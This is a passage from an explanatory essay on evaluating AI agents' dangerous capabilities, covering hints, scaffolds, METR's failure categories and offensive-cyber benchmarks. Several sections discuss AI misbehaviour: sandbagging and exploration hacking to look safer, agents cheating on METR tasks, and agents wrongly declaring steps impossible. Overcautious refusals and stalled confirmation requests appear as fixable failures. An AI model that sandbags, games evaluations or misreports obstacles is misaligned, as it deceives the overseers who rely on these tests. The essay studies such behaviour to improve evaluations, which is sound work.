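Most of POPE's gain in single-attempt success on the hard problems also appeared without guidance, when the model received only a reward for correct answers. Because a reward contains no mathematics, the model may already have been able to do the mathematics, though rarely. If every hard problem had a 0.57% chance of success per attempt, which is the untrained model's average, all 128 attempts at a problem would fail 48% of the time. Failing all 128 attempts is therefore consistent with a small ability to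 solve the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the skill is usually there before training. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, a 32B model solved about 9 percentage points more before training than after. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

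With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made existing solutions more frequent but did not create new ones. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, let a model solve problems it had not solved before.

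Two later results support the same conclusion, though neither is a strong test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already solved them on 23.5% of single attempts, so they were hardly beyond its ability. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised single-attempt success by 2.1 points and lowered success within 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop that would be one problem on a set of 30.

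### What would count as a new ability?

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a skill, and the same data can fit two definitions. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, Yue and colleagues count the problem as within its capacity. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional account, a model has a capability only if it succeeds reliably when it tries, and one success in 256 is not reliable. Training that raises the success rate to one in two would then give the model a capability it lacked.

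There is also no natural cutoff for the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that the original models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, but an agent that manages people in Cairo can't try a thousand times and keep the best result.

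Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that training gives tool-using agents new ability, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7B model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents, then gave the trained and untrained models 64 attempts at each question. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the untrained agent solved 77 of 100 and the trained agent solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. The trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

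Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of what the agent can do, but the counts are small. If each of the six questions had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. They also describe training as shifting probability among strategies the model already had, which sounds more like using existing abilities more often than gaining new ones. They define an agent's capability boundary as every problem it could solve with unlimited attempts, and shifting probability among existing strategies can't expand that boundary.

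The comparison with imitation is stronger. A third copy of the model imitated expert searches for the same 200 training questions and then solved only 73 of the 100. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation did not, while the reverse happened once.

*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, reports a larger difference. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before it, and the earlier model solved only one problem that the later one did not. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so with more attempts the earlier model may also have solved some of the problems that only the later one solved.

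Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely takes a model beyond what it can already sample, so they add a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find the problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, train it to imitate the teacher's reasoning on 20 of them, and then run reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Of 538 problems that the original models had not solved, the trained models solved 226.

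Twenty examples per round is very little teaching for so large a gain, which suggests, by the same reasoning as with the locked models, that much of the ability was already there and the original tests missed it. Some of the starting scores look too low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, within 256 attempts, whereas the smaller Qwen3-4B that Qu and colleagues used solved 48.1% on a single attempt. The models come from different releases, but a limit on answer length, or some other setting, may have held the larger one back. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score to 36.7%, slightly more than the 33.3% it reached with the teacher's help.

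*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the earlier evidence on both sides is observational. Researchers compare models before and after training without knowing what the original model contained. A better experiment would supply the missing content and test whether reinforcement learning then uses it.

*Select and Improve* (2026) comes close to this with artificial arithmetic problems, some of which suit working forwards from the start and others backwards from the end. Models first learned one method or both, then underwent reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only one method improved on the problems that suited it and made essentially no progress on the others. Models that had learned both picked between them at random at first, then learned which to use for each kind of problem. In this small setting, reinforcement learning reduced failures from choosing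 the wrong method but did not teach models a method they had never learned.

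## What does this mean for tests of dangerous abilities?

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could break into computers on its own or help someone else do it. A low score is often part of the case that the model is safe to release. Agents A and B from the earlier table would both score low on such a test, because each succeeds in 1.8% of runs. But a single tip raises A's success rate to 90% and leaves B's at 2%.

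An evaluator who concludes from A's 1.8% score that it lacks the ability makes A look safer than it is, because a user may find the tip in a textbook or work it out in an afternoon. The opposite error is to test A with the tip and report 90% as what it would do alone. A developer who makes this mistake may withhold a useful model, or prepare for an agent that attacks by itself when the realistic danger is an expert using the model as an assistant.

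### Who supplies the hint?

How much help a test should include depends on who would be using the model. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to represent attackers with different levels of skill at getting the most out of a model, subject knowledge, and computing power. For example, a novice may lack a specialist's ability to write a precise prompt or notice a wrong answer.

| Threat | Help the test should include |
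|---|---|
| A specialist working with the model | Hints that narrow the search, the best available scaffold, many attempts |
| A novice working with the model | Ready-made scaffolds, public guides, and prompts that take no expertise, such as "keep going" |
| An agent acting without a person | No task-specific hints, but a large budget, memory, and whatever information its surroundings contain |
| Someone with a copy of the model's weights | All of the above, plus further training |

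For the specialist, Redwood Research proposes "human-bounding elicitation", in which a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. If the team has more labour and skill than the real attackers would, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The comparison is fairly easy to make for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It stops working once the weights are public, because no red team can represent every researcher who might later improve the model.

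The unhinted score is the natural one to use for a novice, who can't supply expert hints, but an agent can also get hints in other ways. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The second model in effect started with a hint that no person had written. A test that always starts from an untouched system would miss this advantage.

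### Fixable failures and real ones

Evaluators can't try every prompt and scaffold, so they need a rule for which failures to treat as evidence that a model lacks an ability. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of leading models, proposed sorting failures by how easy they would be to fix.

A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly every task. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds, waiting for a confirmation that will never come, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget left. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix might hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

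The evaluator first improves the prompts, tools and training on a practice set of tasks. On the test set, the evaluator still corrects spurious failures by rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can correct tradeoffs or count them as failures, provided that they made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice set.

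Discovery failures fall into all three groups. METR counts a failure as spurious when an agent uses only a few of its tools although they suit the task badly. The failure is a tradeoff when the agent uses a tool in one place but neglects it in another where it would have helped, and it is real when the agent lacks a fact or hint specific to one task. METR's rule would let the evaluator tell the agent in the shop to "read the help page before you start", because that advice would suit almost any task. It would not let the evaluator add "use `merge`", which applies only to this task.

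The resulting score lies between the unhinted and fully hinted scores. It estimates what the agent could do in a well-designed general scaffold, which is a sensible target for an agent working alone. It underestimates what the agent could do with help from a specialist, who would supply the task-specific advice that the rule excludes.

According to METR's accompanying guide to autonomy evaluations, the procedure underestimates a model if evaluators overlook failures that are easy to fix, and overestimates it if they treat real failures as spurious. Counting a corrected run as a success can also overestimate the model, because it assumes that the agent would have finished the rest of the task. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the three groups behave as it expected.

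### How much can better elicitation add?

In 2024, METR also measured how much training and scaffolding improved results on 195 fairly easy tasks. The original GPT-4, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of them in a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%, a rise of 26 points before rounding. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

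METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose another 8 percentage points to 38%, an increase within the margin of error.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They suggested that an evaluator should never test a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions and use tools, and that quick improvements after that would be modest. METR was cautious about the second point because it had tried only some known techniques and lacked full access to the model. It also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its simplest one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is.

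METR still follows much of the 2024 procedure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small practice set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. They also check whether the agent had enough budget and whether it cheated. The result is a *time horizon*, the task length (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which the agent should succeed half the time.

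METR's late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much these choices matter. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons that could be too low. Some of the failed runs were on faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR points out that this correction is biased, because it looked for faults only where the agent had failed. Counting successful cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold instead of METR's, the estimate was less than an hour.

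Both higher estimates were within the original margin of error, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But METR also relied on OpenAI's word that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and had not suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify these statements independently.

Cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. A run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it has the ability being tested, because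 it succeeded by a route the evaluator didn't mean to test and might have done the task honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut.

Under AISI's standard checklist, its researchers should set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep the test tasks out of the material used for elicitation, and look for egregious failures that they can fix. AISI's researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat techniques that failed.

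### Tests that vary the information

Some cybersecurity benchmarks build graded hints into their tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which the solver must recover hidden text. It can break a task into subtasks so that evaluators can see how far an agent got. The subtasks also reveal part of the solution, so scores with and without them measure different things.

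Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, vary the information more explicitly. They collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one, and it receives one of four amounts of information:

- Level 0 provides only the program's code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed.
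- Level 3 adds the repair and the repaired code.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and far more at the two higher levels. The level 0 figure understates its ability to find flaws, because the agent could look for any flaw but got credit only for the intended one. In a separate search of 431 current projects without descriptions, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

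The most realistic level depends on the threat. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1, on the grounds that a developer investigating a bug report has the code and a description, and that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. That is reasonable for a developer, but Wang and colleagues designed level 3 around an attacker who studies a published repair before everyone has installed it. Because this attacker can see the repair, withholding it would make the test too hard.

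CyberGym's results also include some failures that METR would call spurious. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only about 2.5%, partly because it often asked the user for confirmation and then stopped. GPT-5 improved without any hints, from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. An evaluator who tested it only with minimal reasoning would have missed about two thirds of what it could do.

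*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to longer tasks on 15 web applications and 8 simulated company networks. On the web tasks, the least informative level gives the agent only the application's address, the next adds which pages contain flaws, and the last adds the type of flaw. On the networks, the levels give an entry point, then a map, then details of known weaknesses.

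| GPT-5.5 | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt, least information | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| At least one success in three attempts, least information | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average attempt, more concrete hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that agents failed the web tasks mainly because they explored too little. Agents mostly stayed on the obvious pages, and GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws two steps from the starting page but 11% of those six steps away. Telling agents which pages were flawed raised success by up to 21.8 points, which suggests that reaching the page was a large part of the difficulty, though deeper flaws might also be harder to exploit.

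The table also shows that three unaided attempts found nearly as much as one attempt with hints, so an attacker who lacks the hints may only need to try more times. In both kinds of task, most of GPT-5.5's failures remained after the hints, so discovery was far from its only problem.

### What developers report

Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for its 2024 model o1, OpenAI placed the model below its "medium" risk threshold for cybersecurity. It wrote that o1 often had good insights but sometimes carried them out poorly, which is an execution failure. In other cases, o1 stuck with a strategy that wasn't working or missed an insight the task required, either of which could be a discovery failure.

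OpenAI also attributed much of the gap between o1 and an earlier preview version to the preview following instructions better. Under METR's rule, trouble following simple instructions is usually a spurious failure. To judge how firmly the evidence supports the card's "below medium" rating, a reader would need to know how many failures were of each kind and how many remained after someone supplied the missing insight.

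In the 2026 cards, developers treat some models as dangerous from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards matched to that rating. A developer that does this no longer needs to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so underestimating that ability matters less. OpenAI still places all three models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the argument that they lack the ability still matters there.

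These reports also draw on outside tests. Anthropic and the developers of the Kimi and GLM models have used CyberGym in their system cards. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real software without planted flaws or published solutions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. Choosing the scaffold after seeing the results inflates the figure slightly, because the best one may have been lucky. That is acceptable for an upper bound, and an attacker would also choose the best scaffold.

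### When an agent declares a step impossible

A test can also end too early because the agent gives up. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) studied this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* using ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Each task awards up to 16 points for progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The benchmark's usual scaffold ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool. With a limit of 2,000 turns, more than 90% of runs by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ended this way.

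Kang and colleagues changed the scaffold to answer each such reply with a fixed request to continue, and had the model summarize its work when the context grew too long. The average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The request contained no information about the task, so a novice or a few lines of code could have sent it.

In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, at least one summary contained the claim that some step was impossible. Kang and colleagues then compared runs on the same task in which the model had judged a particular step impossible with runs in which it had not.

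| | Achieved the step after judging it impossible | Achieved the step, no such judgment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10.6% | 21.8% |
| MiMo | 13.7% | 28.7% |

Some of the judgments were wrong, since the agent went on to do what it had declared impossible. But the judgments may not have caused the lower success rates, because a run that is going badly is more likely both to produce a pessimistic summary and to fail. The comparison is also uneven, because runs with the judgment counted as successful only if the agent succeeded afterward, while the others counted if it succeeded at any point.

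A modified scaffold called SCoRe provides a more direct test. It restarts the model from a summary when 4 of the model's last 20 replies contain no tool call, and has the model record "impossible" steps as unproven. The following scores are DeepSeek's averages on the 21 tasks where a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken full control.

| Scaffold | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Stops when the model stops | 3.51 |
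| Continues with ordinary summaries | 5.95 |
| Adds early restarts only | 6.14 |
| Adds relabelling only | 5.32 |
| Adds both (SCoRe) | 6.65 |

Relabelling helped when the scaffold also restarted the model early, but on its own it scored lower than ordinary summaries. With 21 tasks and three runs each, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The results are much stronger evidence that continuing helps than that pessimistic notes cause failure.

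For an evaluator, the most important result may be that neither model ever took full control, the top of the scale, under the usual stopping rule, but both sometimes did with SCoRe. DeepSeek did so on 9.5% of the 21 tasks and MiMo on 23.8%. The original zeros would have looked like clear evidence that both models lacked the ability. Using SCoRe cost more (an average of $2.82 per DeepSeek run, compared with $0.21) but required no expertise in the subject.

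### Which stage stops the agent?

A single score for a long task doesn't show where the agent got stuck. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, looked for the bottlenecks in two scenarios set in a simulated company network. The study varied who made the plan. In one condition, a human expert supplied an ordered list of subtasks. In another, the model wrote its own list from a stated objective. In the third, the model received the objective and had to investigate the network and decide everything as it went.

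For each subtask supplied by the expert, Lohrasbi and colleagues calculated how far each model's use of tokens, attempts and time exceeded the average for the other models. This shows where a model needed more resources than the others, but it doesn't reveal stages that are equally hard for every model. To identify the main bottleneck in the whole run, they had five language models read the record and vote. The table gives the leading diagnosis for four models from late 2025.

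| | Expert's plan | Model's own plan | No plan beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Execution for three, tie for one | Planning for all four | Planning for two, recovery for one, tie for one |
| Scenario 2 | Planning for two, recovery for one, tie for one | Execution for three, tie for one | Planning for three, one missing |

("Recovery" means that the agent had evidence of a failure but did not change its approach.)

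Scenario 1 fits the distinction between discovery and execution well. The agents failed mostly in execution when they had an expert's plan and mostly in planning when they didn't. Scenario 2 shows nearly the reverse. The expert's list told the agents what to achieve at each stage, but the judges found that the agents still assumed permissions and passwords they had not checked, so supplying a plan evidently doesn't prevent every planning failure.

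These diagnoses don't establish causes. Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run for each combination of model, scenario and mode, and no human checked the votes. At least four of the five judges agreed in 12 of the 23 runs behind the table. In 72% to 100% of the judgments, depending on the setting, the judges also blamed the scaffold for part of the trouble. The scaffold used the same model to decide whether a step had worked, and that model sometimes took the creation of a file alone as proof.

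No agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks that the expert set for scenario 2, so the results don't show whether the agents could have done those three. To find out, an evaluator would have to start an agent at the eighth subtask.

### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

Generous hints make a safety claim stronger. If a model keeps failing after a specialist has told it which method to use, it is unlikely to succeed without that advice. For a claim that a model is dangerous by itself, the strongest evidence is success with no hints at all. The same hinted test can therefore be too generous for one purpose and suitable for the other. (The rule has exceptions, since a detailed solution sometimes lowered an agent's score on research tasks.)

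A good case that a model lacks an ability would show that skilled people had tried hints, scaffolds, long runs and further training, and that the model still failed in ways that look like real limitations. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and suggests that a second team then try to find one. METR also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure finds the hidden ability.

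Even then, no finite number of failures shows that success is impossible. If a model fails in 100 independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. A much lower rate may be enough for someone who can easily make a thousand attempts and tell which one worked.

Evaluators can only write hints for routes they have thought of. Redwood Research points out that models may do best with strategies that people would not choose, so training them to imitate human demonstrations can hide what they can do. In one set of machine-learning tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning can find unfamiliar strategies without a person suggesting them, but only if the model sometimes tries them.

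A model might also avoid promising strategies deliberately. Redwood discusses *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on purpose to look safer, and *exploration hacking*, in which it never tries a promising strategy during training, so that training can't reinforce it. One remedy is for a person to suggest the strategy, which is a hint in the sense used here, and check that the model carries it out competently. This works only if people can think of the strategy and recognize a deliberately weak attempt.

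Redwood argues that training on similar tasks should usually remove sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is simple to learn. But a developer may have few similar tasks. If it has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model could still hold back on just one of the other five. Experiments with locked models can't settle the question either, because researchers can only check whether a method recovers performance they have already seen. They can't tell whether it missed an ability that nobody has ever brought out.

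METR took a more modest approach in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and left a safety margin. It projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and estimated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that the dangers in question, such as an AI system speeding up AI research more than tenfold, would require a horizon of more than 20 hours. This argument holds as long as the error in estimating the model's ability is smaller than the margin.

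The margin has become hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate was 11.3 hours. A set of tasks that is unreliable above 16 hours can't distinguish a model just short of 20 hours from one well beyond it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

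METR's recent advice, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, therefore covers ability, but also whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and what past incidents show about how the models behave. Such evidence can support a safety case even when the model could do the dangerous task.

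## How should an evaluator tell the two failures apart?

An evaluator can separate discovery failures from skill failures by running the same tasks several times and changing only what the agent knows. Before the first run, the evaluator must confirm that each task can be completed and decide what to record.

### Check that the route is open

An agent can't discover a command that its permissions block, so the evaluator should work through the intended solution from start to finish, using the agent's account, tools and time limit and starting with the information the agent will see. In the shop, this means typing `help`, finding `merge`, running it, and confirming that the scoring program accepts 371.

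Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend an automatic "oracle solver" for this purpose. It is an item on their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two main kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks *task validity* if an agent can pass without the target ability, or fail despite having it. It lacks *outcome validity* if the scoring program's result doesn't match whether the agent actually succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had task-validity faults and seven had outcome-validity faults.

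Such faults can look like either kind of failure. In one part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. An agent in those runs could take a sensible route and still score zero, which would look like an execution failure in the logs. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some requests were impossible and the right outcome was no change. These passes raise the unaided score and leave less for a hint to improve, so it is worth also running a do-nothing agent. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist to its own benchmark, used a pilot study to find shortcuts and then closed them.

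The route should also be better than what the agent would do otherwise. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks and a collection of specialist models. On one set of astronomy questions, the agent's own language model scored 96.7% alone and the specialist scored 67.1%. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. An evaluator who treated the specialist as the route to discover would have counted almost every run as a successful discovery, even though the specialist was the worse method.

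### Log encounter, uptake and completion

The evaluator should write the rules for these events before seeing any results. For the shop, they might be:

- *Encounter*: the name or description of `merge` appears in the agent's context.
- *Uptake*: the agent runs `merge` on the sales records. Mentioning it in a command is not enough.
- *Completion*: the scoring program accepts the answer. The log also notes whether the answer came from `merge` or from some other method.

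A program can record all three by matching text, much as in the experiments with planted solutions. The note about the method keeps successes by other routes from counting as discoveries.

An evaluator should count runs that hit the time limit as failures. Wiedmann and colleagues leave unfinished runs out of their average scores, and the share of runs that finished ranged from 62% to 95% across their tasks. When unfinished runs are left out, a hint can change the average just by changing which runs finish.

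### Run the same tasks under several conditions

1. Run the agent unaided, with its ordinary prompt and budget. This is the baseline.
2. Add graded hints, one level at a time, and restore the environment and clear the agent's memory before every run. Otherwise a file left over from a hinted run could help the next one. The controls described earlier, such as an irrelevant hint of equal length, belong here.
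3. Replace the hints with an exploration phase. This shows whether the agent can find the missing information without help from someone who already knows it.
4. Run the agent unaided again, with a budget equal to the exploration phase and the task combined. Without this comparison, a gain from exploring could be a gain from having more time.
5. If there are two or more agents, give each one the other's notes as well as its own. An agent that improves only with another agent's notes can use information but doesn't gather it well.

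An evaluator should report the results of each condition separately, because a single adjusted score would hide whether the agent did well alone or only after being told which method to use.

Wiedmann and colleagues have run part of this design on a large scale. They gave agents one of four levels of information: the task alone, the name of the right specialist model, instructions for calling it, or a full recipe. The experiment crossed these levels with three time limits, three model sizes and other settings, for 8,640 runs. On the three tasks where the specialist was the better choice, information mattered most. The gap between the best and worst levels of information was 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs, while the gap between model sizes was 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. The comparison favors information, because the full recipe is close to a worked solution.

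With more time, the small and medium models finished more often, but their average scores fell. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information. An evaluator who tests hints at only one time limit could therefore reach a conclusion that wouldn't hold at another.

### What share of the failures does a hint remove?

A gain of ten points means more for an agent that fails 20% of the time than for one that fails 90% of the time. It helps to divide the gain by the unaided failure rate:

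share of failures removed = (hinted − unaided) / (1 − unaided)

On Zhou and colleagues' Minecraft circuit tasks, hints raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 26.0% to 52.5%, which cut its failure rate by about 36%.

Calling this 36% the share of discovery failures assumes that the hint adds no skill. Some of the hints named the layout to build, so they may have solved part of the task for the agent, which would make the figure too high. The figure would be too low if the hint left out something the agent needed to know. It is also a net figure, since any runs that fail because of the hint offset some that succeed because of it.

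### How many runs are enough?

Take success rates of 26% and 52%, with *N* independent runs in each condition. The 95% interval on the difference is about

± 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / *N* + 0.52 × 0.48 / *N*)

The margin of error on the gain is ±9 points with 200 runs per condition and ±21 points with 40. With 40 runs, the true gain could be anywhere from 5 to 47 points. The share of failures removed is similarly uncertain. For Gemini's 36%, the interval would run from about 24% to 46% with 200 independent runs, and from 7% to 56% with 40.

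Gemini's 200 attempts were not independent, however. They were eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, and eight attempts at one task say less about tasks in general than single attempts at eight different tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of an average score as

*B* / *m* + *W* / (*m* × *r*)

where *m* is the number of tasks, *r* is the number of runs of each, *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. Repeating runs shrinks only the second term. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, *W* is zero, and the eighth run of a task adds nothing to the first.

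The share of the total variance that lies between tasks, *B* / (*B* + *W*), is called the *intraclass correlation*. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 for two OpenAI models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and web searches. The variance is 1 + (*r* − 1) × the intraclass correlation times what it would be with independent runs. For eight runs per task, this makes the interval 1.8 to 2.5 times as wide, so ±9 points becomes somewhere between ±16 and ±23. (The same paper also gives a simpler formula that treats every run as independent, and that one is too optimistic for repeated tasks.)

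Using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of this precision, because a hard task is usually hard with or without the hint. The evaluator should first calculate the gain on each task. To get an interval, a program can then draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and average their gains. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. This interval is only approximate for the Minecraft circuits, because agents carried experience from easier levels to harder ones, so one lucky discovery could improve several later results.

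With a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is better than adding repeats, though a few repeats are needed to see how much the agent varies. An evaluator who cares only about a particular set of tasks, such as ten specific attacks, can ignore the variance between tasks, and then only more repeats can narrow the interval.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop has 50 questions like the one about March, and the evaluator asks each one four times per condition, which gives 200 runs per condition. The counts below are invented.

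| Condition | Encountered `merge` | Used it | Right answer with it | Right answer without it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 90 | 36 | 27 | 13 | 20% |
| Irrelevant hint | 88 | 35 | 26 | 14 | 20% |
| "A command for this exists" | 150 | 110 | 80 | 6 | 43% |
| "Use `merge`" | 200 | 190 | 140 | 2 | 71% |
| Exploration first | 170 | 105 | 78 | 8 | 43% |
| Unaided, same total budget as exploration | 110 | 50 | 37 | 15 | 26% |

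The hint that named the command raised success by 51 percentage points, eliminating 64% of the failures (51/80), while the irrelevant hint had no effect. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the interval on the gain is about ±13 points before accounting for the shared tasks, so the effect is clearly real.

The hint evidently didn't make the agent much better at using `merge`. Unaided, the agent gave the right answer in 27 of the 36 runs in which it used the command (75%). With the hint, it did so in 140 of 190 (74%). This comparison is not conclusive, because 36 runs is a small number and the agent may have found `merge` mostly on easier questions. But the natural reading is that the agent can use `merge` successfully about three times in four and tries it unaided less than one time in five. Most of its unaided failures were discovery failures. Of the 58 failures that remained with the hint,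 most were execution failures, since the agent had used `merge` in 50 of them.

The weaker hint shows where the agent was missing the route. Without a hint, the agent used `merge` in 40% of the runs in which it saw the command. When told that a suitable command existed, it saw `merge` more often and used the command in 73% of the runs in which it saw it.

Exploring first appears to gain 23 points over the ordinary baseline, but only 17 over the run with the same total budget. The interval on the 17-point gain is about ±14, so exploring probably helps, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

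Now suppose this agent reaches 60% with notes from a second agent, and the second agent reaches 62% with its own notes and 45% with notes from the first. Both agents do much better with the second agent's notes, and they do about equally well when given the same notes. So the first agent is worse at exploring, but not noticeably worse at using the notes.

### What the logs can and can't show

An evaluator who had only the logs of the unaided runs could overcount discovery failures. The agent never used `merge` in 151 of its 160 failures (94%), but the hint removed only 64% of the failures, largely because the agent would have mishandled the command in some of the runs where it never tried it.

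Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran into the same limit in a much larger study. They did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and had a language model search some of the logs for particular behaviours. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, 98% of failed runs contained a tool error, but so did every successful run, so the presence of an error does not by itself explain why a run failed.

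Problems in the agent's environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, appeared in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which tests web searches, they appeared in 56% of failures and only 2% of successes. These problems therefore probably caused many of the failures, which would then be neither discovery nor execution failures. But Kapoor and colleagues can't tell whether fixing a problem would have led to success or only to the next mistake.

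They write that finding out would require saving the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correcting the error and replaying the rest. They did not have the resources to do this, but on a small scale the method is a useful supplement to hints. The evaluator of the shop agent could save several runs just after the help page appears, then continue each one a few times with a reminder about `merge` and a few times without. Everything before the reminder would be identical, so any difference in success must come from the reminder or from chance.

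### Can a language model label the failures?

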